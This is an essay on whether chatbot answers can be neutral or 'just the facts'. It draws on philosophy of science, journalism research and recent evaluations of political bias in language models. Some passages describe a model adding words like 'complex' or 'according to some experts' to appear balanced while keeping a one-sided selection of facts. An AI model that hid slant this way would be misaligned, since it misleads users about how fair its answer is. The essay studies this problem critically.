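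The philosopher Philip Kitcher defended the link between relevance and interests by comparing science with map-making. According to the Carnegie Council's page on his 2001 book, *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher thinks that the maps a society makes reveal its interests, and he uses the comparison to discuss how scientists choose what to study. A map of an underground railway leaves out most streets, while a geologist's map of the same city leaves out the stations. Neither map is defective, and no map is ideal for every purpose.

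Kitcher argued that people's success in predicting how things behave indicates that our most successful representations are approximately correct. He did not conclude that maps or scientific theories are inventions. Passengers' interests explain why the railway map shows stations, but they do not affect the order of the stations.

Some philosophers reject Kitcher's account but still tie science to human purposes. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, criticises Kitcher's idea that science aims at truths that are significant for some purpose in some context. He instead draws on the pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey to treat inquiry as an attempt to solve problems, and people have problems only because they have purposes.

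Elizabeth Anderson applied a similar idea to bias in a 1995 paper, *Knowledge, Human Interests, and Objectivity in Feminist Epistemology*. She argued that inquirers want significant truths, which together give an adequate picture of what they asked about. An account made up entirely of true statements can therefore be biased if it leaves out truths that matter to the whole. What matters depends partly on the interests and values behind the question. Anderson thought that values help determine which questions are worth asking and what a complete answer must cover, while evidence determines what the answer is, so the two do not compete.

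Defenders of "just the facts" have a good reply, which is that the user's question can supply the standard for which facts are relevant. If she asks whether evictions fell after a rent cap, the number of evictions is relevant and the number of building permits isn't. The chatbot doesn't have to decide whether evictions matter, because she already has. Weber thought social scientists had a similar role. They could tell someone how to achieve her goal and which other things she values she would have to give up, but the choice of goal was hers.

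The reply works for narrow questions. But when people ask how the cap has worked out, the chatbot has to supply much of the standard itself. This problem was hard to see in Port Ellery because the findings had equal weights. How strongly a finding shows that the cap did more good than harm depends on how much weight we give the people it affects. Five of the eight findings, the four favourable ones and the fall in repairs, concern current tenants. The other three concern people looking for a home, who face fewer flats, fewer new buildings and higher rents where the cap doesn't apply.

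Suppose one reader gives current tenants double weight, so that each finding about them adds or subtracts 2 instead of 1. The full list then scores +3, which takes her from even odds to 8 to 1, or an 89% probability that the cap helped. A reader who gives double weight to people looking for a home gets a score of −3, or an 11% probability. They agree about every fact, and neither has reasoned badly. A chatbot that says whether the cap helped has to adopt somebody's weights. It can avoid this by reporting who gained and who lost, though it must still decide which groups to mention.

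### Depending on values without taking a side

The premise that standards of relevance depend on "interests or values" conflates the two. A railway timetable depends on an interest, since people want to catch trains. If that makes a text value-laden, then no answer is free of values, but the conclusion applies to timetables as much as to political speeches. Someone who asks for a neutral answer about rent control has the narrower worry that the answer will favour one side.

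Weber held that a subject can be significant in the light of our values without our approving of it. His example was prostitution, which he considered a cultural phenomenon just as much as religion or money. He also denied that letting values guide the choice of topic makes the results of research merely personal. He wrote that a correct proof in social science must convince even a Chinese reader, his example of someone who might not share the ethical ideals behind the research. Supporters and opponents of the cap can both want to know what happened to evictions, and can accept the same figure.

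Many sociologists no longer accept Weber's proposal that social science should aim to be value-neutral. Hammersley (2017) argues that the proposal is mostly sound and that the reasons for rejecting it rest largely on misconceptions. Weber argued at length that nobody could do research without any values, so it would be an obvious misreading to think he believed they could.

Still, a standard of relevance that both sides share can be unfair to people outside the dispute. If the tenants' union and the landlords' association both ignore homeless people, an answer that satisfies both may omit them too, much as American news reports before the Gulf War omitted negotiation. Weber saw a version of this problem at his own journal, which invited adherents of every political standpoint but had acquired a recognisable "character" because most of its regular contributors wanted to protect workers and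 improve their share of wealth and culture. He thought this had been fruitful but called it a possible threat to free inquiry, especially if editors deliberately favoured one side when choosing contributors.

His remedy was disclosure. Writers could express their ideals in the journal if they kept readers aware of the standards behind their judgments and showed where analysis stopped and evaluation began. A chatbot could similarly state that it had considered the effects on current tenants and on people looking for a home, and had given neither group priority. That statement makes the answer longer, and a model might well cut it when a user asks for only the facts.

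### Words that describe and judge at once

Values also enter through vocabulary, even when nobody objects to the selection of facts. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams drew attention to *thick* ethical concepts, such as treachery, brutality and courage. The facts limit which actions we can call brutal, but calling an action brutal usually also gives a reason against it. *Thin* concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate an action with much less description.

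Hilary Putnam's favourite example of a word that both describes and evaluates was "cruel", which he discussed in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). Someone who calls a child's teacher cruel is criticising the teacher. A historian who writes that a ruler's cruelty provoked rebellions is explaining the rebellions, and the explanation could be true or false. An editor who cut "cruelty" as opinion would remove part of the explanation.

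The obvious response, associated with the philosopher R. M. Hare, is to split a word like "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude, and keep only the description, which might be "causing great suffering". Putnam objected that this picks out the wrong actions. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel, and a person can be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. To identify cruel actions correctly, we seem to need some grasp of what makes an action cruel, and that brings the evaluation back in.

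Putnam's objection is persuasive against a neutral translation of "cruel" that works in every case, but a chatbot rarely needs one. To describe a particular punishment, it can report that guards gave a prisoner forty lashes and refused him water for two days, and let the reader decide whether to call that cruel. This is harder in a summary of a thirty-year reign, where there is no room for every punishment and "cruel" may be the only accurate word short enough to use.

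A writer who replaces a thick word, one that both describes and evaluates, with particulars has to choose which particulars to include. Mentioning the forty lashes gives a different impression from mentioning the prisoner's earlier crimes, so an instruction to use neutral words can make the reader's impression depend more on the choice of facts. In a summary, the writer may instead use a blander word such as "strict", but that word is also thick and probably misdescribes the ruler.

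Some everyday policy terms mix description and evaluation in the same way. In American housing statistics, a household that spends more than 30% of its income on housing is "cost-burdened". The threshold makes the term easy to apply, but "burdened" suggests that the spending is a hardship, which may not be true of a rich couple who chose an expensive flat. Giving the percentage alone avoids that suggestion. Thick concepts therefore make it unlikely that a model can remove the evaluation from every word it uses, but it can do so for many.

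### Less than perfect neutrality

The ideal this argument attacks resembles the one Thomas Nagel examined in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). For Nagel, we become more objective by stepping back from our view of the world and forming a new conception that describes both us and that view. He treated objectivity as a matter of degree, although his title suggests an endpoint with no position at all. A form of thought is more objective the less it depends on the particular position and makeup of the person who has it. He also argued that an objective view can't capture everything real, since it leaves out what experiences are like for the person having them. Someone who can't escape her own position entirely may still come to depend on it less.

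Heather Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, counts Nagel among the philosophers who think objectivity has one basic meaning. She distinguishes eight senses and leaves out knowledge independent of all human thought, because nobody can check for it. The senses in the table are hers, and the applications to the rent cap are added as illustrations.

| Sense of objectivity | What it requires | Example |
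|---|---|---|
| Manipulable | People can use the result reliably to achieve other things | Planners who rely on the eviction figures can use them to direct aid that works |
| Convergent | Independent methods lead to the same result | Court records and a survey of tenants both show fewer evictions |
| Detached | Nobody uses wishes in place of evidence | A supporter of the cap reports the fall in permits |
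| Value-free | Values play no part in the reasoning | Nobody judges which findings matter |
| Value-neutral | The writer takes a balanced position on a range of values | The answer gives priority neither to current tenants nor to people looking for a home |
| Procedural | The outcome is the same whoever carries out the process | A fixed rule picks the findings |
| Concordant | Competent observers agree in their separate judgments | Supporters and opponents independently find the answer accurate |
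| Interactive | People reach agreement through discussion and criticism | Supporters and opponents argue over a draft until they accept it |

The argument from selection rules out only value-free objectivity, which Douglas doesn't think we should want anyway. She argues that values have legitimate uses in science, such as deciding which errors would be worse, as long as they don't replace evidence. The argument doesn't rule out the other seven senses of objectivity, each of which comes in degrees. An answer can be objective in one sense but not in another, so a user who asks for an "objective" answer hasn't yet specified which sense they mean.

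Procedural objectivity is especially easy to mistake for freedom from values. Anyone with the answer key to a multiple-choice test will give the same marks, but somebody chose the questions. Douglas points out that such procedures remove individual judgment but leave values in the rules. A rule that every answer must contain two findings from each side gives a fair picture of Port Ellery but a slanted one of the city where six of the eight findings are favourable.

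Douglas also argues that scientists learn to write papers in a formulaic style that hides their role as decision-makers. The style "merely masks" their values, she says, and prevents others from examining them. A flat chatbot answer could do the same. But she objects to hiding judgments that the writer still makes, and an instruction to give "just the facts" might change those judgments as well as the style.

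Some critics go further and wrongly infer that no answer can be more neutral than another because none is perfectly neutral. No map is perfectly accurate, but some are much more accurate than others. The critics can reply that accuracy has a fixed standard and neutrality doesn't, since readers with different values disagree about what a fair answer would be. That objection is stronger, and Port Ellery shows how far it holds.

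The next table gives average balance scores per finding. By a given reader's standards, an answer represents the evidence fairly if its average is close to the full list's.

| Who gets double weight | All eight findings | Four favourable findings | Two findings from each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Current tenants | +0.38 | +2 | +0.25 or +0.5 |
| People looking for a home | −0.38 | +1 | −0.25 or −0.5 |

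The scores in the last column depend on whether the answer mentions repairs. The three readers disagree about whether the cap did more good than harm. For each of them, the four-sentence answer overstates the case for the cap by at least a point, while any answer with two findings from each side comes within about an eighth of a point of the right average. So they can agree that the second answer is fairer without agreeing on whose interests matter more.

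This agreement has limits, since a reader who cared only about evictions would find nothing wrong with the four favourable findings, which include the only one that matters to her. Readers who weigh the findings in more ordinary ways could also disagree about which of two nearly balanced answers is fairer. But a model that stops giving four facts on one side and none on the other becomes more neutral by almost any standard that a party to the dispute would defend.

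So if framing includes the selection of facts, no model can fully obey an instruction to drop it. But this tells us little about what the instruction does, because it could still reduce the framing, move it elsewhere or hide it.

### Objectivity as a newsroom ritual

In *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman accused journalists of this kind of concealment. She argued that reporters, who had to meet deadlines, avoid libel suits and satisfy their editors, used claims of objectivity to protect themselves. They invoked it against critics, she wrote, almost as a Mediterranean peasant hangs garlic around his neck to ward off evil spirits. Her evidence came largely from observing work at a daily newspaper with a circulation of about 250,000.

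Tuchman described four procedures, besides checking facts, that let a reporter claim to be objective. One is to present conflicting claims. If a senator says that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in developing a missile, the reporter may have no way to check. It is still a fact that the senator said it, and if the defence secretary denies it, the denial is also a fact. The reporter prints both and leaves readers to decide who is right, with little evidence to go on.

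A writer can also add facts that support a description. One editor objected when an obituary called a man a master musician, but withdrew the objection after learning that the man had played with the bandleader John Philip Sousa.

Quotation marks let a reporter put an opinion into a story without stating it himself. Tuchman watched one reporter question a clergyman about a meeting with a federal prosecutor until the clergyman complained that the prosecutor had been unnecessarily harsh. The reporter later explained that he wanted the quotation so that he wouldn't have to characterise the prosecutor's behaviour himself. A chatbot can do the same by writing "critics argue", even if it hasn't found a critic who makes the argument.

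Tuchman thought the remaining procedure, putting the most important facts first, caused journalists the most trouble because a reporter can't attribute the opening to anyone else. One reporter began his story on an anti-draft rally with the size of the crowd and the number of draft cards on display, which he considered the plain facts. He called a rival newspaper biased for leading with a violent incident when all but two or three of the thousands present had been peaceful. The rival could have defended its opening in the same way, since each side could appeal only to its own judgment of what was newsworthy.

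Tuchman concluded that these procedures may show that a journalist tried to be objective, but not that he succeeded. She calls them rituals, meaning routine procedures with relatively little or only tangential relevance to their goal. But she adds that a ritual can still be the best means known of reaching its goal, as bleeding patients was for curing fevers in the eighteenth century. Her charge is therefore weaker than it sounds, because quotation marks that reporters use to protect themselves may still help readers.

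Her own cases include routines that constrained what journalists could print. In one, tenants of a run-down building had had no heating for days in near-freezing weather, and the absentee landlord said someone was repairing the boiler. An editor checked, found nobody working on it, and added this to the story. His superior still held the story until they had quotations from more tenants, partly for fear of a lawsuit. The motive was self-protection, but readers got a claim that had been checked and accounts from more tenants.

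Such constraints can also keep out true statements. During the 1968 primaries, a political reporter wrote that the New Hampshire vote had badly damaged President Johnson. An editor deleted the statement, though they both preferred Johnson's opponent, Eugene McCarthy. The editor reasoned that presidents control their parties and that the reporter hadn't supported the claim with facts. The reporter had bet the editor that Johnson would not stay in the race, and Johnson withdrew that March. The demand for evidence restrained a partisan, but it also protected the assumption that presidents control their parties, for which nobody in the newsroom had requested evidence.

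Streckfuss (1990) traces the norm of objectivity in journalism to advocates in the 1920s who had realised that people could not be objective, and who wanted journalism to compensate by adopting the rigour of scientific method. On this account, the argument that no selection of facts is free of values was a reason for adopting the routines of objective reporting, so it can't be a sufficient reason for dismissing them.

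Whether a routine reduces slant or only hides it depends largely on whether it can stop a writer from publishing something. The editor's demand for more tenants could have stopped the story about the heating from running. A requirement to name a source that readers can check might prevent a chatbot from making an unsupported claim, and a requirement to report the strongest finding on each side would force it to change a one-sided list. But a model can follow an instruction to sound objective by writing flat sentences and adding an occasional "according to some experts", while choosing the same facts as before.

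## Rival standards of a neutral answer

People who call an answer neutral may mean any of at least seven things. Each standard is sensible for some purpose, but the same answer often meets one and fails another. A claim that an instruction made a chatbot more neutral therefore means little until we know which standard it refers to.

| Standard | An answer is neutral if | What an examiner compares the answer with |
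|---|---|---|
| Unloaded wording | It has no words that praise or blame | A list of loaded words, or the examiner's own ear |
| Equal space | Each side gets as many words or points as the other | The other half of the same answer |
| Due weight | Each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources | A body of sources |
| Midpoint | Its overall position is halfway between two poles, such as two parties | The positions of the poles |
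| Equal treatment | The model gives matching help when the sides are swapped | The answer to the swapped request |
| Perceived fairness | Readers on both sides consider it fair | Readers' reports |
| Equal effect | It helps or hinders each side's prospects to the same degree | Readers' views or votes, with and without the answer |

Due weight comes from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Editors must represent the significant views published in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources, regardless of how popular the views are with the public or the editors. A view held by only a tiny minority may get no space, which is why the article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern flat-Earth believers. The policy also covers tone. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) bases an eight-part definition of neutrality on the policy. One part requires proportionate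 coverage, and several others concern judgemental or persuasive language.

### When the evidence is lopsided

Whether vaccines cause autism is a factual question, and the evidence strongly indicates that they don't. The claim of a link spread after the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper on 12 children in *The Lancet* in 1998, which the journal retracted in 2010. A 2019 Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no more autism among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine than among those who hadn't, and other large studies have had similar results.

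The wording standard is almost no help in catching omissions. The sentence "In 1998 a leading medical journal published a paper suggesting a link between a vaccine and autism" is calmly worded and true, but it leaves out that the journal later retracted the paper.

Equal space makes matters worse because it produces *false balance*, which means giving two views similar prominence when the evidence strongly favours one. Suppose that nine of ten equally strong, independent studies found no link and one found a link, a split that overstates the support for the claim. A reader starts out thinking a link is 50% likely, and each study doubles or halves her odds, as the findings about Port Ellery's rent cap did.

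| What the answer reports | Probability she gives to a link |
|---|---|
| All ten studies | 0.4% |
| One study from each side | 50% |
| Four studies that found no link, and nothing else | 6% |

A list with four findings on one side and none on the other badly misled the reader in Port Ellery, but on whether vaccines cause autism, such a list leaves her much closer to the truth than the balanced one does. In an experiment Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke published in 2013, people who read a news article with claims from both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism than people who read only the claims against a link, and more likely to think that experts were divided.

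Due weight is the best standard for answering whether vaccines cause autism. An answer would mention the 1998 paper that suggested a link, say that it was retracted, and spend most of its length on the later studies. But somebody has to decide which sources are reliable. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had told the public that vaccines do not cause autism, changed its website to say that this claim is not evidence-based. A model that relied on the agency would have changed its answer that month, unlike one that relied on the published studies.

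The other standards all fail because they take the two sides as given. The midpoint between "vaccines cause autism" and "they don't" is something like "they sometimes do", which the evidence doesn't support either. Equal treatment would require equally convincing essays for and against the link. A parent who is sure that a vaccine harmed her child may see any accurate answer as unfair. An answer that affected both camps equally would have to leave belief in the link as strong as before.

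### When the question turns on values

Whether a state should execute murderers is a different kind of question, because evidence matters to only some of the arguments. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing research couldn't show whether the death penalty raises homicide rates, lowers them or has no effect. Since 1973, American authorities have also exonerated at least 200 people who had been sentenced to death. But someone could accept both points and still think that the worst murderers deserve to die, and someone else could reject execution even if it deterred murder.

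Equal space works much better on this question, since no study could show that one side deserves less space. But the writer still has to decide what the sides are. An answer that gives equal space to keeping and abolishing the death penalty may leave out people who would keep it only for terrorism, or who would halt executions until the courts make fewer mistakes.

Due weight works less well on moral questions than on medical ones, because reliable sources are harder to identify. Recent polls have found that a little over half of Americans support the death penalty, while every member of the European Union has abolished it. Wikipedia's policy excludes polls as a measure of weight, but published sources also differ between countries, so the weight a model gives each view depends on which countries' sources it uses.

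A neutral midpoint is hard to locate because the apparent middle can be one side's position. For example, executing a few of the worst murderers is halfway between executing all of them and executing none, but it is also roughly the law in American states that keep the death penalty.

Equal treatment works well as a standard of neutrality. An examiner can request the best case for the death penalty and the best case against it, then check whether one essay is longer, better supported or more heavily qualified. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses this standard, but its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that two models used as judges weighted parts of the same grading instructions differently.

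One problem with judging neutrality by perceived fairness is that opposing partisans can each see the same material as biased against them. In 1985 Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported that pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students who watched the same American television coverage of the 1982 massacre in Beirut each thought it favoured the other side. If both sides complain about an answer, it may be neutral or may just have annoyed everyone. Complaints that mostly point the same way are better evidence of a slant, though they are still evidence about readers' perceptions. Harrison (2025) reports this pattern in users' impressions of popular models.

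The standard of equal effect conflicts most sharply with the others. Suppose most readers have heard that executions might deter murder, but few have heard about death-row exonerations. A complete and well-proportioned answer will then turn more people against the death penalty than towards it, only because the facts on one side are new to them. To equalise the effect, a chatbot would have to play down the exonerations or exaggerate the case for executions.

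### Neutral aims and neutral effects

A government is neutral in its aims if it never acts on the view that one way of life is better than another, and neutral in its effects if it leaves people equally able to pursue whatever way of life they choose. The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished these ideas in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and criticized both as principles of government.

The distinction matters for language models because their slant is often unintended. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT as designed not to conceal relevant facts or viewpoints in order to nudge users in a particular direction. That rule concerns aims, so a model can follow it and still give a one-sided answer, for example by omitting repairs to rent-capped buildings because its training text seldom mentioned them.

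A standard based on effects would catch that case, but it needs a baseline. Another philosopher, Alan Montefiore, imagined two children who each want their father's support in a quarrel. The father knows that if he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. Similarly, a chatbot that declines to discuss a ballot measure may help whichever campaign has more money for advertising.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) use this point about inaction as one of several arguments that no AI system can be completely neutral. They also argue that a moderate view is itself a political position, that the ideal of neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility, and that no one could verify complete neutrality because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Training also introduces biases, they argue, and a model that is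 neutral on average can still give a biased answer in a particular case.

These arguments are good, but each counts against a particular standard. The remark about moderates refutes the midpoint standard but not the due-weight standard. The remark about inaction counts against refusals if we care about effects. Answers that are lopsided at random are a nuisance to the people who get them, but they don't amount to slant. None of the arguments shows that a model can't treat two mirrored requests alike.

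Fisher and colleagues still propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, quoting Raz that it "can be a matter of degree". In a single answer, a model can refuse the question, avoid it by offering something related, present all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label the answer as biased. A whole system can respond in the same way to every user, mirror each user's politics, or come with a public account of its leanings. The last way is a market of systems with different leanings, which people can compare or choose between.

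Several of these standards conflict. A system can't both ignore a user's politics and mirror them. Presenting all reasonable viewpoints produces long answers and, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge, can lead to false balance. In their example of avoidance, a model asked what share of a budget should go to schools might reply that the current share is 30%. This reply gives "just the facts", but a reader may take it as an endorsement of 30%.

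They also tested the framework on four models. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several reasonable viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21%. These models are now old, GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and a small human check found 75% agreement. The "several viewpoints" label also doesn't show which facts the model chose to support each viewpoint.

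### What could reveal a missing fact

An examiner can detect an omission only by comparing the answer with something outside it. For example, an answer on the death penalty might give three arguments for it (retribution, deterrence and comfort for victims' families) and three against it (cost, delay and damage to a country's reputation). It uses no loaded words and gives each side the same space, but it leaves out the fact that courts have sentenced innocent people to death.

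Checking for due weight could reveal the omission of wrongful convictions, because they are prominent in almost any serious collection of writing on the death penalty. Judging by perceived fairness could also reveal it if the readers were well informed, since an opponent of the death penalty might notice the gap. An experiment on readers' views might find that the answer left them more favourable to executions than a fuller one did, without showing which missing fact was responsible. The swapped request may not help at all, since a model that omits wrongful convictions from a balanced answer may also omit them from the case against the death penalty.

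Due weight is useful because it calls for a list of what the answer could have included, but examiners seldom build one. Vlahos and colleagues gave four language models the eight-part definition and had them judge articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok wrote. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, about 86% of the ratings stayed the same. Either the definition matched the standard the models already applied or it had little effect on them, and in both cases the ratings depended far more on the choice of judge than on the written standard. The models also rated each article by itself, so they had only their own knowledge of what a proportionate account would contain.

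### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation is one of the most detailed attempts by a developer to measure political bias in ordinary answers. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one refers to "racist border militarization".

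GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, acted as the model judge and scored each answer on five axes:

| Axis | What the judge penalises |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the political stance in the question |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own |
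| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one perspective or omitting others where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

Only asymmetric coverage directly concerns selection. It applies only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so it avoids false balance on vaccines, but the judge must still decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

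The judge then gave an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones and did better on every axis, so the improvement wasn't confined to tone. Neutral and slightly slanted questions produced little or no bias, while charged questions produced moderate bias. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The most common failings were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation.

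OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity, which it sets out in the Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. Even these answers did not score zero, so a model could meet OpenAI's standard and still register some bias. The gap between GPT-5's score and the reference score would therefore be more informative than GPT-5's score alone.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to one in a hundred of those could show signs of bias.

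The judge is the weak point in detecting slanted selection. GPT-5 thinking graded GPT-5 models, including itself, and models that learned from similar text may lack the same facts. If they all give little weight to a policy's effect on repairs, the judge won't penalise an answer for leaving it out. The score also measures how biased the answers are but not in which direction, so a model that leans left on half the topics and right on the other half could score the same as one that always leans left.

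OpenAI understandably excluded answers that rely on web search, because separate systems find and select the sources. But choosing sources is part of selecting what an answer includes, and chatbots often search when users ask about current events. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study that graded source selection. Four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time. The figure combines all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how often the sources were the problem.

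OpenAI's researchers told Axios that the public probably perceives more bias in the company's models than they had measured (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025). In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* announced a broader test OpenAI had since built of how well its models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's election statement, updated in October 2026, cites the 2025 political evaluation and gives no newer scores.

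### Scoring whole texts

A common alternative is to classify the stance of a whole text. For Sweden's 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a social media caption. Each combination had neutral, positive and negative versions. Six models produced 148,302 responses, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted them into six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, and refusal. The researchers had not yet finished checking the labels against human coders.

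On the neutral prompts, GPT's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent for 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok's texts were mostly one-sided in favour for 50 proposals, and DeepSeek's for 38. No model's texts were mostly against any proposal, partly because even a neutral prompt could invite agreement, such as a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

Bruinsma and colleagues then averaged each model's stances on a scale from −2 to +2 and compared them with the parties' positions. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology turned this into a claim about the midpoint in its press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

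The averages give that claim weak support. Grok scored −0.46 on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, which looks like mild opposition, but the score averages 12 texts in favour, 37 against and 25 that were neutral or ambivalent. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across topics when they compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They concluded that the models' moderate overall positions came from strongly partisan positions that offset one another.

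The study coded every party's position as 1 or 2 points for or against a proposal, never as zero. In the measured distances, a model that wrote only neutral texts would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party's politics.

Stance labels can detect one kind of omission, because a text counts as "only in favour" when it mentions no opposing view. Otherwise, they reveal little about how a text's content was selected. The neutral category includes descriptive, unclear and balanced texts, and a text that sets four strong arguments against four weak ones could easily end up there. Scores that record direction have the same limit. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans put election questions to ChatGPT in their own accounts, and two model judges rated each answer from −3, favouring the Democrats,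 to +3, favouring the Republicans. A rating of −1 could reflect a loaded adjective or a missing fact, and the score alone does not distinguish between them.

GPT did well on one test of neutrality and poorly on another. It was the most neutral of the six models in the Swedish study. The Washington Post's test checked whether thirty-word answers included arguments from both sides. Schaul found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while more than 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers included both sides. The tests differed in language, task and answer length as well as in their standards of neutrality.

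## What changes when a model is told to be neutral

The simplest way to test a neutrality instruction is to ask the same model the same question with and without the instruction, then compare the answers. Several research groups have done something close to this. Most measured how slanted the answers seemed to readers or a model judge, and hardly any recorded which facts the answers contained. We therefore know much more about how the instruction affects perceived slant than about how it affects which facts the answers include.

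### Less perceived slant, more ambivalent words

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers to Americans without saying which model had written them. In total, 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments about which way the answers leaned, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, although Republicans saw a stronger slant.

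The researchers also gave the models a short instruction to take a neutral stance. Perceived slant fell, particularly among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. Harrison reports that the neutral answers were more likely to include words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides".

In one example, a model from Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty because executions leave no room for a second chance, and readers thought this answer leaned left. It mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. A Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments on both sides and said there was no widespread consensus. If these answers were a fair sample, the instruction would have changed which arguments appeared as well as how they were worded. But the models came from different companies, and on average readers saw Google's models as close to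 neutral anyway, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the instruction.

A model can also add ambivalent words without adding any facts. Suppose it adds this sentence to the flat answer about Port Ellery, which gives four findings in favour of the rent cap and none against: "This is a complex issue, and all sides deserve careful consideration." The balance score is still +4. The extra sentence may help the reader a little, because it suggests that the cap has drawbacks. But she doesn't learn what they are, and she may trust the four findings more because of it.

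The drop in perceived slant could therefore mean that the answers became less slanted or only hid their slant better. The vocabulary evidence doesn't settle which happened, since words like "complex" would become more common in both cases.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how a group of experts agreed on standards for judging neutrality. One rule prohibits empty ambivalence, which means that language suggesting nuance has to reflect content that really is complex and must not disguise a one-sided response. The experts also decided that the right standard depends on the question. If a user asks for the case for one side, a model that refuses to write it has failed to be neutral. A standing instruction to be neutral could cause that failure because it applies even when the user asks for a one-sided case.

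Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested an instruction to be neutral, not one to give just the facts. Hall told Harrison that people might see bias in an answer that adopts the tone of "I'll just tell you facts". The three planned to study questions on which the facts are clear. Until someone does, we shouldn't assume that asking for "just the facts" lowers perceived slant as much as asking for a neutral stance.

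In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about a later round of the study, Hall writes that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when evaluators considered them unslanted. This is good news for a company that wants to sell one chatbot to everybody. The result could also mean that people call an answer unslanted partly because they like it.

### An instruction that says what to include

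Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested a more specific instruction. They collected 200 questions from Reddit posts, covering 20 American controversies such as gun control and abortion. GPT-5.4 answered each question in its usual way and then in a "balanced" format, with one short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence acknowledging tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement. It also wrote answers arguing for only one side.

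The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans, asked them for their position on each issue, and had them rate answers from GPT-5.4 and four other models. The table shows approval of GPT-5.4's answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
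| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |

The balanced instruction almost closed the gap. Approval rose by 0.08 among conservatives and fell by only 0.03 among liberals. Both groups liked the balanced answer nearly as much as one that argued their own side, so a company could use it without losing much approval.

This instruction probably changes more than the tone, because it partly determines which arguments the answer includes. An answer can't consist of four findings in favour of a rent cap if half of it has to come from the cap's opponents. But the model still chooses the arguments within each paragraph. Stray and colleagues point out that one side might have found its arguments weak, but the similar approval from both sides suggests that this wasn't a general problem. The approval is weaker evidence about whether the answers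 left out arguments that readers had never heard of, because readers wouldn't notice those omissions.

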